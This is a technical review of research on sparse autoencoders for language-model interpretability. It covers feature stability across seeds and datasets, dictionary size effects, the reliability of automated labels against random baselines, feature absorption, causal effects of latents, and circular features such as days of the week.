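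Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2, enough runs to estimate how often each latent reappears. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, while 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Longer training shrank this unstable group, but it still made up about 8 per cent of latents after 10 billion tokens.

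The unstable latents mattered less to the model. They fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and word fragments appeared far more often in their descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency, and removing the unstable ones still did less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Counting shared latents therefore overstates how much two SAEs differ in what they contribute to the model. Song and colleagues also found less agreement between SAEs on rare latents, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest and 0.96 for the most frequent.

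Gerasimov and colleagues think the unstable latents often represent the same part of activation space in different ways. They built artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. Separately trained SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The spark condition explains this difference, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable latents of different runs span similar subspaces, but the effective dimension of these subspaces is around 60 per cent of the full space's dimension, and even random subspaces of that size overlap a great deal.

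The kind of SAE also affects the result, but the studies disagree about how. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK SAEs. So did Gerasimov and colleagues, whose ReLU SAE had 81 per cent stable latents but explained less of the variance, 83 per cent against 89. Song and colleagues found the opposite. Their ReLU SAE had many latents that rarely fired, which lowered its average.

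### Other training data

SAEs trained on more data share more features, even after reconstruction has nearly stopped improving. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's rule. For BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents per batch instead of per token, the shared fraction was 2, 17 and 29 per cent respectively. For ReLU SAEs it was 28, 41 and 47 per cent. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE.

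These figures may even be too high. Ghosh and colleagues show three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same initial weights. The same problem affects Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, which may partly explain why latents match from one layer to the next.

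Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on five datasets of different kinds of text and found that each pair shared between 26 and 59 per cent of latents. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time it is run on the same data, provided that no two have equal variance. But across the five datasets its directions mostly didn't match at all, and the best pair shared 15 per cent. Agreement across datasets is therefore better evidence than agreement across seeds that a latent reflects something about the model.

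### When the dictionary grows

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether an SAE of any size finds a set of units that is unique, complete and indivisible. They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B.

Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. The reconstruction improves if a latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and gets worse if it duplicates what is already there. The outcome depended largely on the highest cosine between the new decoder direction and any direction already present, so they sorted latents by that cosine, with a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest.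 One of them fired on "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smallest SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, twice the increase in the SAE that had the latent.

The remaining latents overlapped with existing ones, and Leask and colleagues could swap them in. Sometimes several narrow latents replaced a broad one, a pattern called feature splitting. In other cases, one latent in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". Larger dictionaries therefore combine latents as well as split them.

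The researchers looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each of 49,152 directions. It represented the direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent of the original SAE from five options 73 per cent of the time.

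The stitching result is good evidence that small SAEs are incomplete, but the meta-SAE result is weaker evidence that large ones fail to find indivisible units. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and whatever is specific to Einstein may be in the remaining 45 per cent. A network could also represent Einstein with a separate direction that lies near those of other scientists. A meta-SAE would still find a "scientist" component, because nearby directions have something in common whether or not the network builds one from the other.

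Peng and colleagues reach a different conclusion about size. They assume that activations are exact sparse sums of fixed directions, called atoms, and that inputs combine the atoms freely enough. Under those assumptions, any smaller dictionary that still fits exactly must use at least twice as many active entries on some input. They illustrate this with an invented word, "sidewalktree", which replaces two words with one when a tree stands by a sidewalk. Describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". They also prove that an SAE with the right sparsity but too few entries for all the atoms should learn roughly the most common ones, and that larger SAEs should keep these and add rarer ones.

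A narrow latent can stop a broad one from firing on some inputs. In an example that Paulo and Belrose mention, a latent for the token "lion" may keep a latent for words starting with L from firing on that token. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that this splitting is temporary and that the broad latent should return once the dictionary is large enough. They tested this on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the latents in SAEs of size 4,096 had matches in every larger size. For word prefixes, places and biological species, the largest or second-largest SAE recovered each level of the hierarchy best, and some broad latents did vanish at middle sizes and return.

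That is direct evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries only break features into smaller pieces. It doesn't contradict the stitching result, since the theory also predicts that small SAEs will be incomplete. But an embedding model's output serves a different purpose from a middle layer of GPT-2, where Leask and colleagues did most of their work, and nobody has yet shown that broad latents return there. Applying the theory also requires choosing the sparsity well without knowing its true value.

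### Making SAEs agree, and what that would prove

Several methods improve agreement between separately trained SAEs. Nelson and colleagues let a latent take negative values, so that opposite directions no longer need separate latents. On Pythia-160M, this raised the average cosine similarity from 0.81 to 0.87 and the overlap between active latents from 40 to 63 per cent, but made reconstruction slightly worse. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the latents a fixed order during training, so that they can no longer be shuffled. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the latents that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents.

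Nelson and colleagues also tried an encoder that refines its code in five steps. Separately trained SAEs with this encoder agreed almost perfectly on artificial data made from a random dictionary. On Pythia-160M, they had the lowest reconstruction error of all the versions tested, but their codes overlapped by only 38 per cent, less than those of plain TopK SAEs. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser. It is also possible that Pythia's activations aren't sparse sums from one fixed dictionary, in which case a better encoder would make more good solutions possible.

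Disagreement between two SAEs doesn't prove that either is wrong. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data built from 80 known directions. Each SAE contained close matches for the true directions, with an average cosine of 0.95, but the average between SAEs was only 0.77 because the surplus latents differed from run to run. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out more generally in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that latents beyond the number of concepts must either stay dead or duplicate others, but nobody knows that number for a language model.

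Agreement doesn't prove that the SAEs are right, either. Since an L1 penalty favours the diagonal SAE for the coloured shapes, SAEs trained from a hundred seeds could all learn "red triangle" and its three companions, even if the next layer responds only to red. They would agree because they were all trained to use fewer and smaller code values. Pooling the most frequent latents can't correct this bias and may strengthen it.

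Agreement between SAEs can rule out that a latent is an accident of one training run. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable group almost disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. So the stability in the trained GPT-2 depends on something the model learned, and measuring it can reveal a failure that description scores don't show.

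### Whether different language models share a feature space

Comparing SAEs from two language models is harder, because their decoder directions lie in different activation spaces. One space may have 768 dimensions and the other 2,304, in which case the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined. Researchers can still compare how strongly two latents fire on the same text, using only their code values. They can also compare how the directions are arranged within each model, for example whether the directions for "red" and "triangle" are at right angles in both.

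Lan and colleagues' 2024 paper on universal feature spaces combines the two. It pairs latents whose values rise and fall together on the same text, then measures how similarly the two sets of decoder directions are arranged. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, the spaces that the features span remain similar even across language models. The paper doesn't compare the models' activation vectors point by point.

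Two dictionaries can have similarly arranged latents that represent different things. The axis and diagonal dictionaries for the coloured shapes each consist of four arrows at right angles or opposite to one another, and a 45-degree rotation turns one into the other. If red is paired with red triangle and so on around the circle, the two arrangements would be identical under a measure that ignores rotations, even though one dictionary describes properties and the other whole objects. Similar training text could also produce similar arrangements, since cities occur near other cities in any large collection of writing. A claim that two models share individual features therefore needs evidence that the paired latents fire on nearly the same inputs, including inputs chosen to separate a property from those it usually occurs with. For example, a latent that has so far fired only on red triangles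 could be tested on a red square.

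## Whether a latent with a clear description is one the network uses

Most people know a latent by its label, such as "references to coffee". The label is based on texts on which the latent fires, so it describes what activates the latent. Whether the network uses the latent's direction depends on what later layers do with it. Many papers nevertheless conclude from a convincing label that the model has a feature of that name.

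### How a latent gets its label

The simplest way to describe a latent is to run a lot of text through the network, collect the passages on which the latent has its highest values, and look for what they have in common. An SAE can have millions of latents, so researchers now mostly use language models to do this. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a model explains a latent and then predicts its activity from the explanation. This test follows a procedure that OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons in 2023.

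*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests that take less compute. In "detection", a model must use the label to pick out the texts that contain a token on which the latent fires. In "fuzzing", the model sees texts with special characters around some tokens and judges whether those are the tokens on which the latent fires.

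Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version of detection. For each of 200 latents per SAE, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the texts that activated the latent most strongly, and it wrote a short label. They then gave a second copy of the model the label and 100 texts, 50 that activated the latent and 50 random ones that didn't, and asked it which were which. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

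A latent can score highly on this test even if it doesn't fire on many of the cases its label covers. Suppose a latent labelled "coffee" fires on only half of all texts about coffee, and one text in a thousand is about coffee. The 50 texts that activate the latent are all about coffee, so the label identifies them correctly. The 50 random texts include, on average, only 0.025 coffee texts on which the latent doesn't fire, so it will almost always score 1.

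The test also doesn't change the network. *Position*, the February 2026 paper on causal claims, says that a good score shows that a description predicts when the latent fires on new text, but not that the latent has any causal role.

### Scores on random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues reasoned that if high scores require meaningful directions, an SAE with random directions should score badly. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. In one baseline, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. This SAE's labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an SAE trained without the restriction.

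One stricter baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained everything else, and another did the same with the encoder rows. The researchers compared all four SAEs on three further measures. Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs the activations. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing tests whether transferring latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language spoken there.

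| SAE (BatchTopK, layer 12) | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A latent that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction can still move partway toward a feature. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so a latent could combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of the feature's direction and reach a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can match a given feature exactly is practically zero, but every latent can match one partly. This freedom doesn't explain all of their results, though. When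 they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with such a feature, probing accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

The unrestricted encoder matters more for the label scores, because a label describes when a latent fires and the encoder determines that. The score of 0.88 therefore shows that labels reveal little about the decoder directions, but it doesn't show that a randomly chosen reading of the activations is easy to describe. The baseline with a random encoder tests that better, and only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7.

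The causal editing scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. The benchmark learns which latents to transfer, rather than editing one at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), the same procedure selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of about 65,000 latents in three SAEs trained on the same layer. With thousands of directions to choose from, a learned selection could probably produce a good edit even if no single direction meant anything.

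The paper's abstract slightly overstates the baselines' performance when it says they "match" trained SAEs. In repeated runs on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics and not as a verdict on SAEs.

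They also tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the true directions. Each activation summed about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and the SAEs had 3,200 latents. When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but closely matched only three of the 3,200 directions, while a TopK SAE found 99.9 per cent of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, even the TopK SAE found only 43 per cent, and the other three designs found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all common ones. All four explained 71 per cent of the variance. On Gemma's activations, the random baselines came about as close to the TopK SAE as to the others.

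Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced every weight matrix in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the activations of both the original and the randomised models, and used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to label 100 latents per SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In a control that gave each token a fresh random vector at each occurrence, the scores were close to chance.

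The randomised models did worse when they were small. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier result for a one-layer transformer, where label scores did separate a trained network from a random one.

Latents of a random network can have good labels because the network still receives the tokens, and random weights don't erase the differences between them. A latent that fires only on the word "Tuesday" has a simple and correct label whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Their labels accurately described the text, but not anything the network had learned to do with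 it. Average label scores don't reflect this difference, although Gerasimov and colleagues' measure of how often a latent reappears in other SAEs does.

### Metrics that separate trained SAEs from untrained ones

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) developed two scores that do distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. They used the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and pictures that people had labeled with attributes, such as whether a bird has a striped belly.

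The first score measures how well latents match an attribute. A computer program picks the latent whose activity best fits the pictures with that attribute, then keeps adding the latent that best fits the pictures not yet covered until another no longer helps. The attribute counts as detected if any latent in the set is active. Larger dictionaries are more likely to match an attribute by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

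For the second score, they made pairs of pictures that differ in exactly one attribute. If a solid belly becomes striped, the latents matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. A latent that matched "striped" only because striped birds tend to appear against a certain background would fail, since the background stays the same.

These were the only metrics in the study that reliably separated the two kinds of SAE. They also showed a drawback of larger dictionaries, which matched the annotations better but often responded less accurately when an attribute changed. An untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than Korznikov and colleagues', because none of its weights have been trained. The researchers changed the picture and recorded the latents, so the test shows what the latents respond to, but not what CLIP or DINOv2 does with the information.

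### Inputs that the label covers but the latent misses

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the problem behind Paulo and Belrose's "lion" example, where a specific latent keeps a broader one from firing. They called it feature absorption.

Suppose a layer stores "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" along (0, 1). The word "sun" then gives the activation (1, 0) and "short" gives (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each feature codes "short" as (1, 1), and the values in this code sum to 2. Another SAE could have the decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) and compute its code as

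z₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) and z₂ = ReLU(1.41 h₂)

It codes "sun" as (1, 0) and "short" as (0, 1.41). Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty for "short" is now 29 per cent lower, the same reduction as for the diagonal latents in the coloured-shapes example. Here, though, only one combination has its own latent. The first latent still fires on every other word that starts with S, so anyone reading its top examples would label it "starts with S".

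Chanin and colleagues produced this effect in a small experiment with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When a specific feature occurred only together with a general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the decoder direction of the specific feature's latent became a mixture of both features' directions.

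They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using the task of naming a word's first letter. One latent in layer 3 identified words beginning with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of cases it catches, and 1 is perfect.) This latent did not fire on the token "short", but another latent, which fires on forms of that word, did. The second latent's decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction of a linear probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

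Removing the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. Removing only the part of the latent's contribution that was not along the probe's direction had no significant effect. So the model was using "starts with S" on this token, but the information came from a latent people would label "short". Someone who removed only the S latent would see no change on "short" and might wrongly conclude that the model didn't need to represent the first letter.

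Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. No SAE latent identified first letters as well as a linear probe did. The measured rates are probably too low, because the metric counts a case only if the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent has by far the largest effect. The metric also stops working after layer 17, because by then the attention layers have moved the first-letter information to a different token.

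First letters are a convenient test because every word's first letter is known. For other concepts, researchers need a way to find inputs that should activate a latent. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a latent fired and asked it to write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. The method doesn't use the latent's label, so a badly worded label can't lower the measured sensitivity.

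In an SAE with about a million latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested latents had label scores of at least 0.9. Most of these passed, but 82 (about 6 per cent) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (about 2 per cent) fired on a fifth or fewer. The researchers could test only latents that fired often enough and still fired on shortened passages, which excluded 79 per cent of the latents in SAEs of this size. The excluded latents may well be less reliable.

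The new passages might have been poor imitations, so human judges compared them with the originals without knowing where each passage came from. The judges rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, and 83 per cent of the passages that had activated it.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider in all seven designs that Tian and colleagues compared. Peng and colleagues saw the average recover in embedding models, but it showed no recovery on Gemma 2 2B at widths of up to a million latents.

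### What a latent does to the output

A label can also be wrong about a latent that the network does use. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tested public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B whose latents had automatic labels. One latent at layer 29, near the end of the model, was labelled "references to coffee" but fired on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the model completed a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, it wrote about a coffin. When the researchers suppressed the latent, the model used words such as "casket" instead, as the latent's activity on "coff" suggested it would.

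Another coffee latent, at layer 18, behaved as expected from its label. It fired on words for coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and weakening it removed coffee from a description of a Swedish breakfast. A third latent had the label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" but also fired on exposure in photography. The paper's examples were hand-picked, so they show that such errors occur but not how often.

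Even with a correct label, the effect of a latent can vary from one prompt to the next. Removing it always moves the reconstruction along its decoder direction, but later layers process the change together with the rest of the prompt. To see what comes out, Hoang and colleagues compared the model's logits, its scores for every possible next token, with and without the latent:

Δ = logits(reconstruction without the latent) − logits(full reconstruction)

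They repeated this on up to 64 prompts per latent and averaged the cosine between each pair of resulting Δ vectors. If removing a latent always lowers the score of "France" and changes little else, the average is close to 1. If a latent instead helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, removing it might lower the score of "apple" on two prompts and "car" on two others. Two of the six pairs of prompts then have a cosine of 1 and the other four have a cosine of about 0, so the average is about 1/3.

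Hoang and colleagues first examined latents that the causal editing benchmark had selected for changing a city's country. Facts about countries don't depend on the prompt, so one might expect these latents to have stable effects. Few did:

| SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B | Latents with enough data | One consistent direction of effect | Effects with some other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
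| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30% |

These counts depend on thresholds the researchers chose, and many latents fitted none of the patterns they defined, including 62 per cent of those in the ReLU SAE. A less strict definition would find more latents with a consistent effect, but probably not enough to make such latents typical, since only five out of 7,715 met the original definition.

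Latents involved in copying and following rules were even less consistent. Of the 239 selected, counting each task and SAE separately, only three had a consistent direction of effect. But these latents still mattered. In one task, the prompt gives arbitrary rules, such as answering "find" when "produce" and "smell" both appear, and the model has to spot the trigger words among others. Removing nine of the TopK SAE's latents lowered accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

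A latent's effect can vary even when the network uses it. A latent that helps with copying, for example, should affect different words in different prompts. But the variation is a reason not to steer a model by label alone, because knowing what activates a latent isn't enough to predict which words will become more likely when someone strengthens it.

Researchers also shouldn't dismiss a latent because they can't describe it. Some latents fire on a large share of all tokens, so their top examples have little in common. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that when researchers removed the subspace of these latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, few new dense latents appeared. If SAE training produced them regardless of the data, as many people suspected, they should have come back. Some of the original dense latents tracked a token's position in the text,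 and others were related to how certain the model was about the next word. People who look only for latents with clear topics would probably overlook both kinds.

### Six levels of claim

Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels. Most of the apparent conflicts between these results are between claims at different levels, so the ranking makes it easier to see where the results agree.

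| Level | What a researcher has to show | Evidence from the studies above |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a prediction made without them | Heap and colleagues: word identity passes this test even in random networks |
| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | Chanin and colleagues: linear probes find first letters more accurately than single latents do. Tian and colleagues and Klotz and colleagues also test what latents detect |
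| 3. Identification | The method recovers the feature's own direction, apart from order, sign and scale | Korznikov and colleagues: on artificial data, most SAEs miss most directions |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation | Korznikov and colleagues: SAEs with near-random decoders do about as well here as trained ReLU SAEs |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Chanin and colleagues: the "short" latent supplies the first letter. Hoang and colleagues: sets of latents support copying and rule-following |
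| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts effects inside the model and on its behaviour that nobody used to construct it | None of the studies above gets this far |

A good label supports claims near the bottom of this scale. It shows that a latent's value carries information about a property people can name, which is a claim about representation. If the latent also fires nearly every time the property is present, that latent alone is enough to detect the property, which is a claim about accessibility. The claim that the network uses the latent is at the fifth level, and no label score can support it, because scoring a label never involves changing the network.

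Shi and colleagues caution that a claim at one level need not imply the claims below it. The near-random SAEs do well on substitution without having identified any directions. The latent for "coff" had the effect its activity suggested, although its label, "coffee", was wrong. A researcher therefore needs separate evidence for each claim.

The sixth level requires predictions in new situations, and Hoang and colleagues' results suggest why these are difficult. Predicting what removing a copying latent will do requires knowing which word the model should copy given the prompt and how later layers retrieve it. Even a perfect label for one latent would not be enough, because the effect depends on how several parts of the network work together.

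### How papers word their claims

The pilot study in *Position* compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. It distinguishes three kinds of evidence, taken from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. The weakest is observing that two things occur together. A stronger kind is changing one thing and seeing the effect on another. The strongest is knowing what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

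Each claim received one rating for its method and another for its wording. A linear probe, for example, provides only the first kind of evidence, and removing a component provides the second. A claim worded with "correlates with" counts as the first kind, one with "mediates" as the second, and one with "encodes", "computes" or "*the* circuit" as the third.

The wording was stronger than the method supported in 99 of the 185 claims with valid ratings, or 53.5 per cent. Because the sample of papers was small, the true rate could be from about 44 to 63 per cent. Most of these claims were one step too strong, but 23 were two steps too strong, typically because the method was a trained probe and the claim was that the model "encodes" something. The rate was 53 per cent both in abstracts and elsewhere, so the limited space in abstracts doesn't explain the overly strong wording.

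Claude Opus 4.5 made the first set of ratings, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated them from the same instructions. Their agreement on the gap between wording and method was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The instructions were strict. They gave a claim that a component "may encode" something the same rating as a claim that it does, and they counted "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists, even if the writer only meant the circuit just described. Reclassifying 12 claims that depended entirely on such conventional phrases lowers the rate to 47 per cent.

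Shi and colleagues' scale gives some support to the view in *Position* that the gap comes from unsettled vocabulary. They call their lowest level "representation" and describe a feature at that level as "statistically encoded" in the activations. The pilot study puts "represents" and "encodes" in its strongest category. By the pilot study's standard, a paper would therefore overstate its result by two steps if it used these words as Shi and colleagues define them and had a successful probe as its evidence.

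## Whether a feature can be more than a single direction

A latent in a standard SAE is one number attached to one direction, so it can only represent something that gets stronger or weaker. The days of the week form a cycle, so a network that has to count days forward could sensibly store all seven in a ring. If some features are rings, curves or planes, no single latent can fully represent one, however well the SAE is trained.

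### When two dimensions make one feature

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the inputs. The length of the list is the feature's dimension. By this definition alone, any two unrelated properties would together count as a two-dimensional feature. To rule out such pairs, they call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two parts that either vary independently or never occur together. They suggest the latitude and longitude of place names as an example of independent parts, and breeds of dog as an example of parts that never occur together.

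When all four kinds of coloured shape are equally common, they are reducible in both ways. On the original axes, colour and shape are independent. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the four points become (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (0, −1.41) and (−1.41, 0), so one coordinate is always zero. The test therefore correctly finds no true two-dimensional feature here, but we can't use it to decide whether the features are the properties or their combinations.

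A circle passes the test. Suppose the activation is (cos θ, sin θ), with every angle θ equally likely. The two coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because when the first is 1 the second must be 0, and when the first is 0 the second must be 1 or −1. Rotating the axes doesn't make the coordinates independent, because the distribution is the same after any rotation. The coordinates also aren't nonzero only one at a time, since both are nonzero at almost every angle.

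The test rarely gives such a clear answer on real data. Seven exact points for the days of the week differ from a full circle because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the data. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how close a feature comes to being reducible. They also acknowledge that the test is purely statistical, so a feature can pass it even if the network never uses it as a unit.

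### Days and months on a circle

To search for such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small, they found three groups whose rebuilt activations formed circles, with the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. The SAEs helped find these features even though no single latent represented a whole feature.

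The researchers then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering all 49 combinations for days and all 144 for months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so although it has the circles, it evidently can't use them for this task.

For the intervention, they fitted a plane in which the days lie on a circle. They moved the activation for "Monday" to where, say, Thursday should be, and set the rest of the activation, outside the plane, to its average over all the prompts. In early layers of both larger models, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. They had calculated the new point from the label "Thursday" alone, so the plane must contain enough information for later layers to identify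 the day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the point's angle around the circle.

Activations can also fall between the days on the circle. Mistral's activation for "very early on Monday" was shifted towards Sunday, and the one for "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday.

The evidence for days and months is fairly strong, but it doesn't show how common such features are. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents and were unsure why they had not found more interpretable examples. There may be few, or most may have more than two dimensions and be harder to recognise in a plot.

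### How many latents a circle needs

Suppose an SAE has n latents for a circle of radius 1, with their directions evenly spaced, and only one may be active at a time. If an activation lies at an angle δ from the nearest direction, the best value for that latent is cos δ, and the reconstruction misses by sin δ. Neighbouring directions are 2π/n apart, so δ is at most half of that, and the largest squared error, relative to the squared length of the activation, is

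sin²(π/n)

This is 14.6 per cent for 8 latents and 3.8 per cent for 16. Reducing it to 1 per cent takes 32 latents, and to 0.01 per cent takes 315. The number of latents therefore depends on the precision required, even though the feature is a single circle.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a general lower bound on the number of latents needed to reconstruct a feature that fills part of a d-dimensional space. If at most k latents may be active, with k smaller than d, this number grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^((d−k)/k), where ε is the largest error allowed relative to the activation's length. With one active latent, the bound grows as 1/ε for a circle and 1/ε² for a sphere in three dimensions, so ten times the precision takes about a hundred times as many latents for the sphere.

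If two latents may be active, four are enough for the circle. The directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can rebuild every point exactly. But the L1 penalty still favours more, just as it favours the diagonal latents for the coloured shapes, because the values in a code add up to less when a latent points closer to the activation. If the two nearest latents rebuild each point exactly, the average sum over the circle is tan(π/n)/(π/n):

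| Latents on the circle | Largest squared error, one active | Average sum of the code, two active and no error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.146 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.038 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 0.010 | 1.003 |

The sum can never fall below 1, so the benefit of extra latents soon becomes small, but it never quite disappears. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, with the best possible codes and a moderate penalty, adding any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the loss of a dictionary that has only a basis. Their proof covers the L1 penalty and doesn't extend to TopK SAEs. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* raises a practical worry about this, which is that an SAE might spend latents on finer slices of a common curved feature instead of learning rarer features. ("Manifold" is the usual word in this literature for a curve or curved surface.)

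Trained SAEs do not follow the calculation neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where concepts such as age, temperature, colour and the day of the week lie on curves or curved surfaces. An SAE could in principle represent each concept with a small fixed group of latents that spans its subspace, but none of the five did. The reconstruction of a concept kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the dimension of its subspace, because each latent covered only part of the curve or surface and many overlapped.

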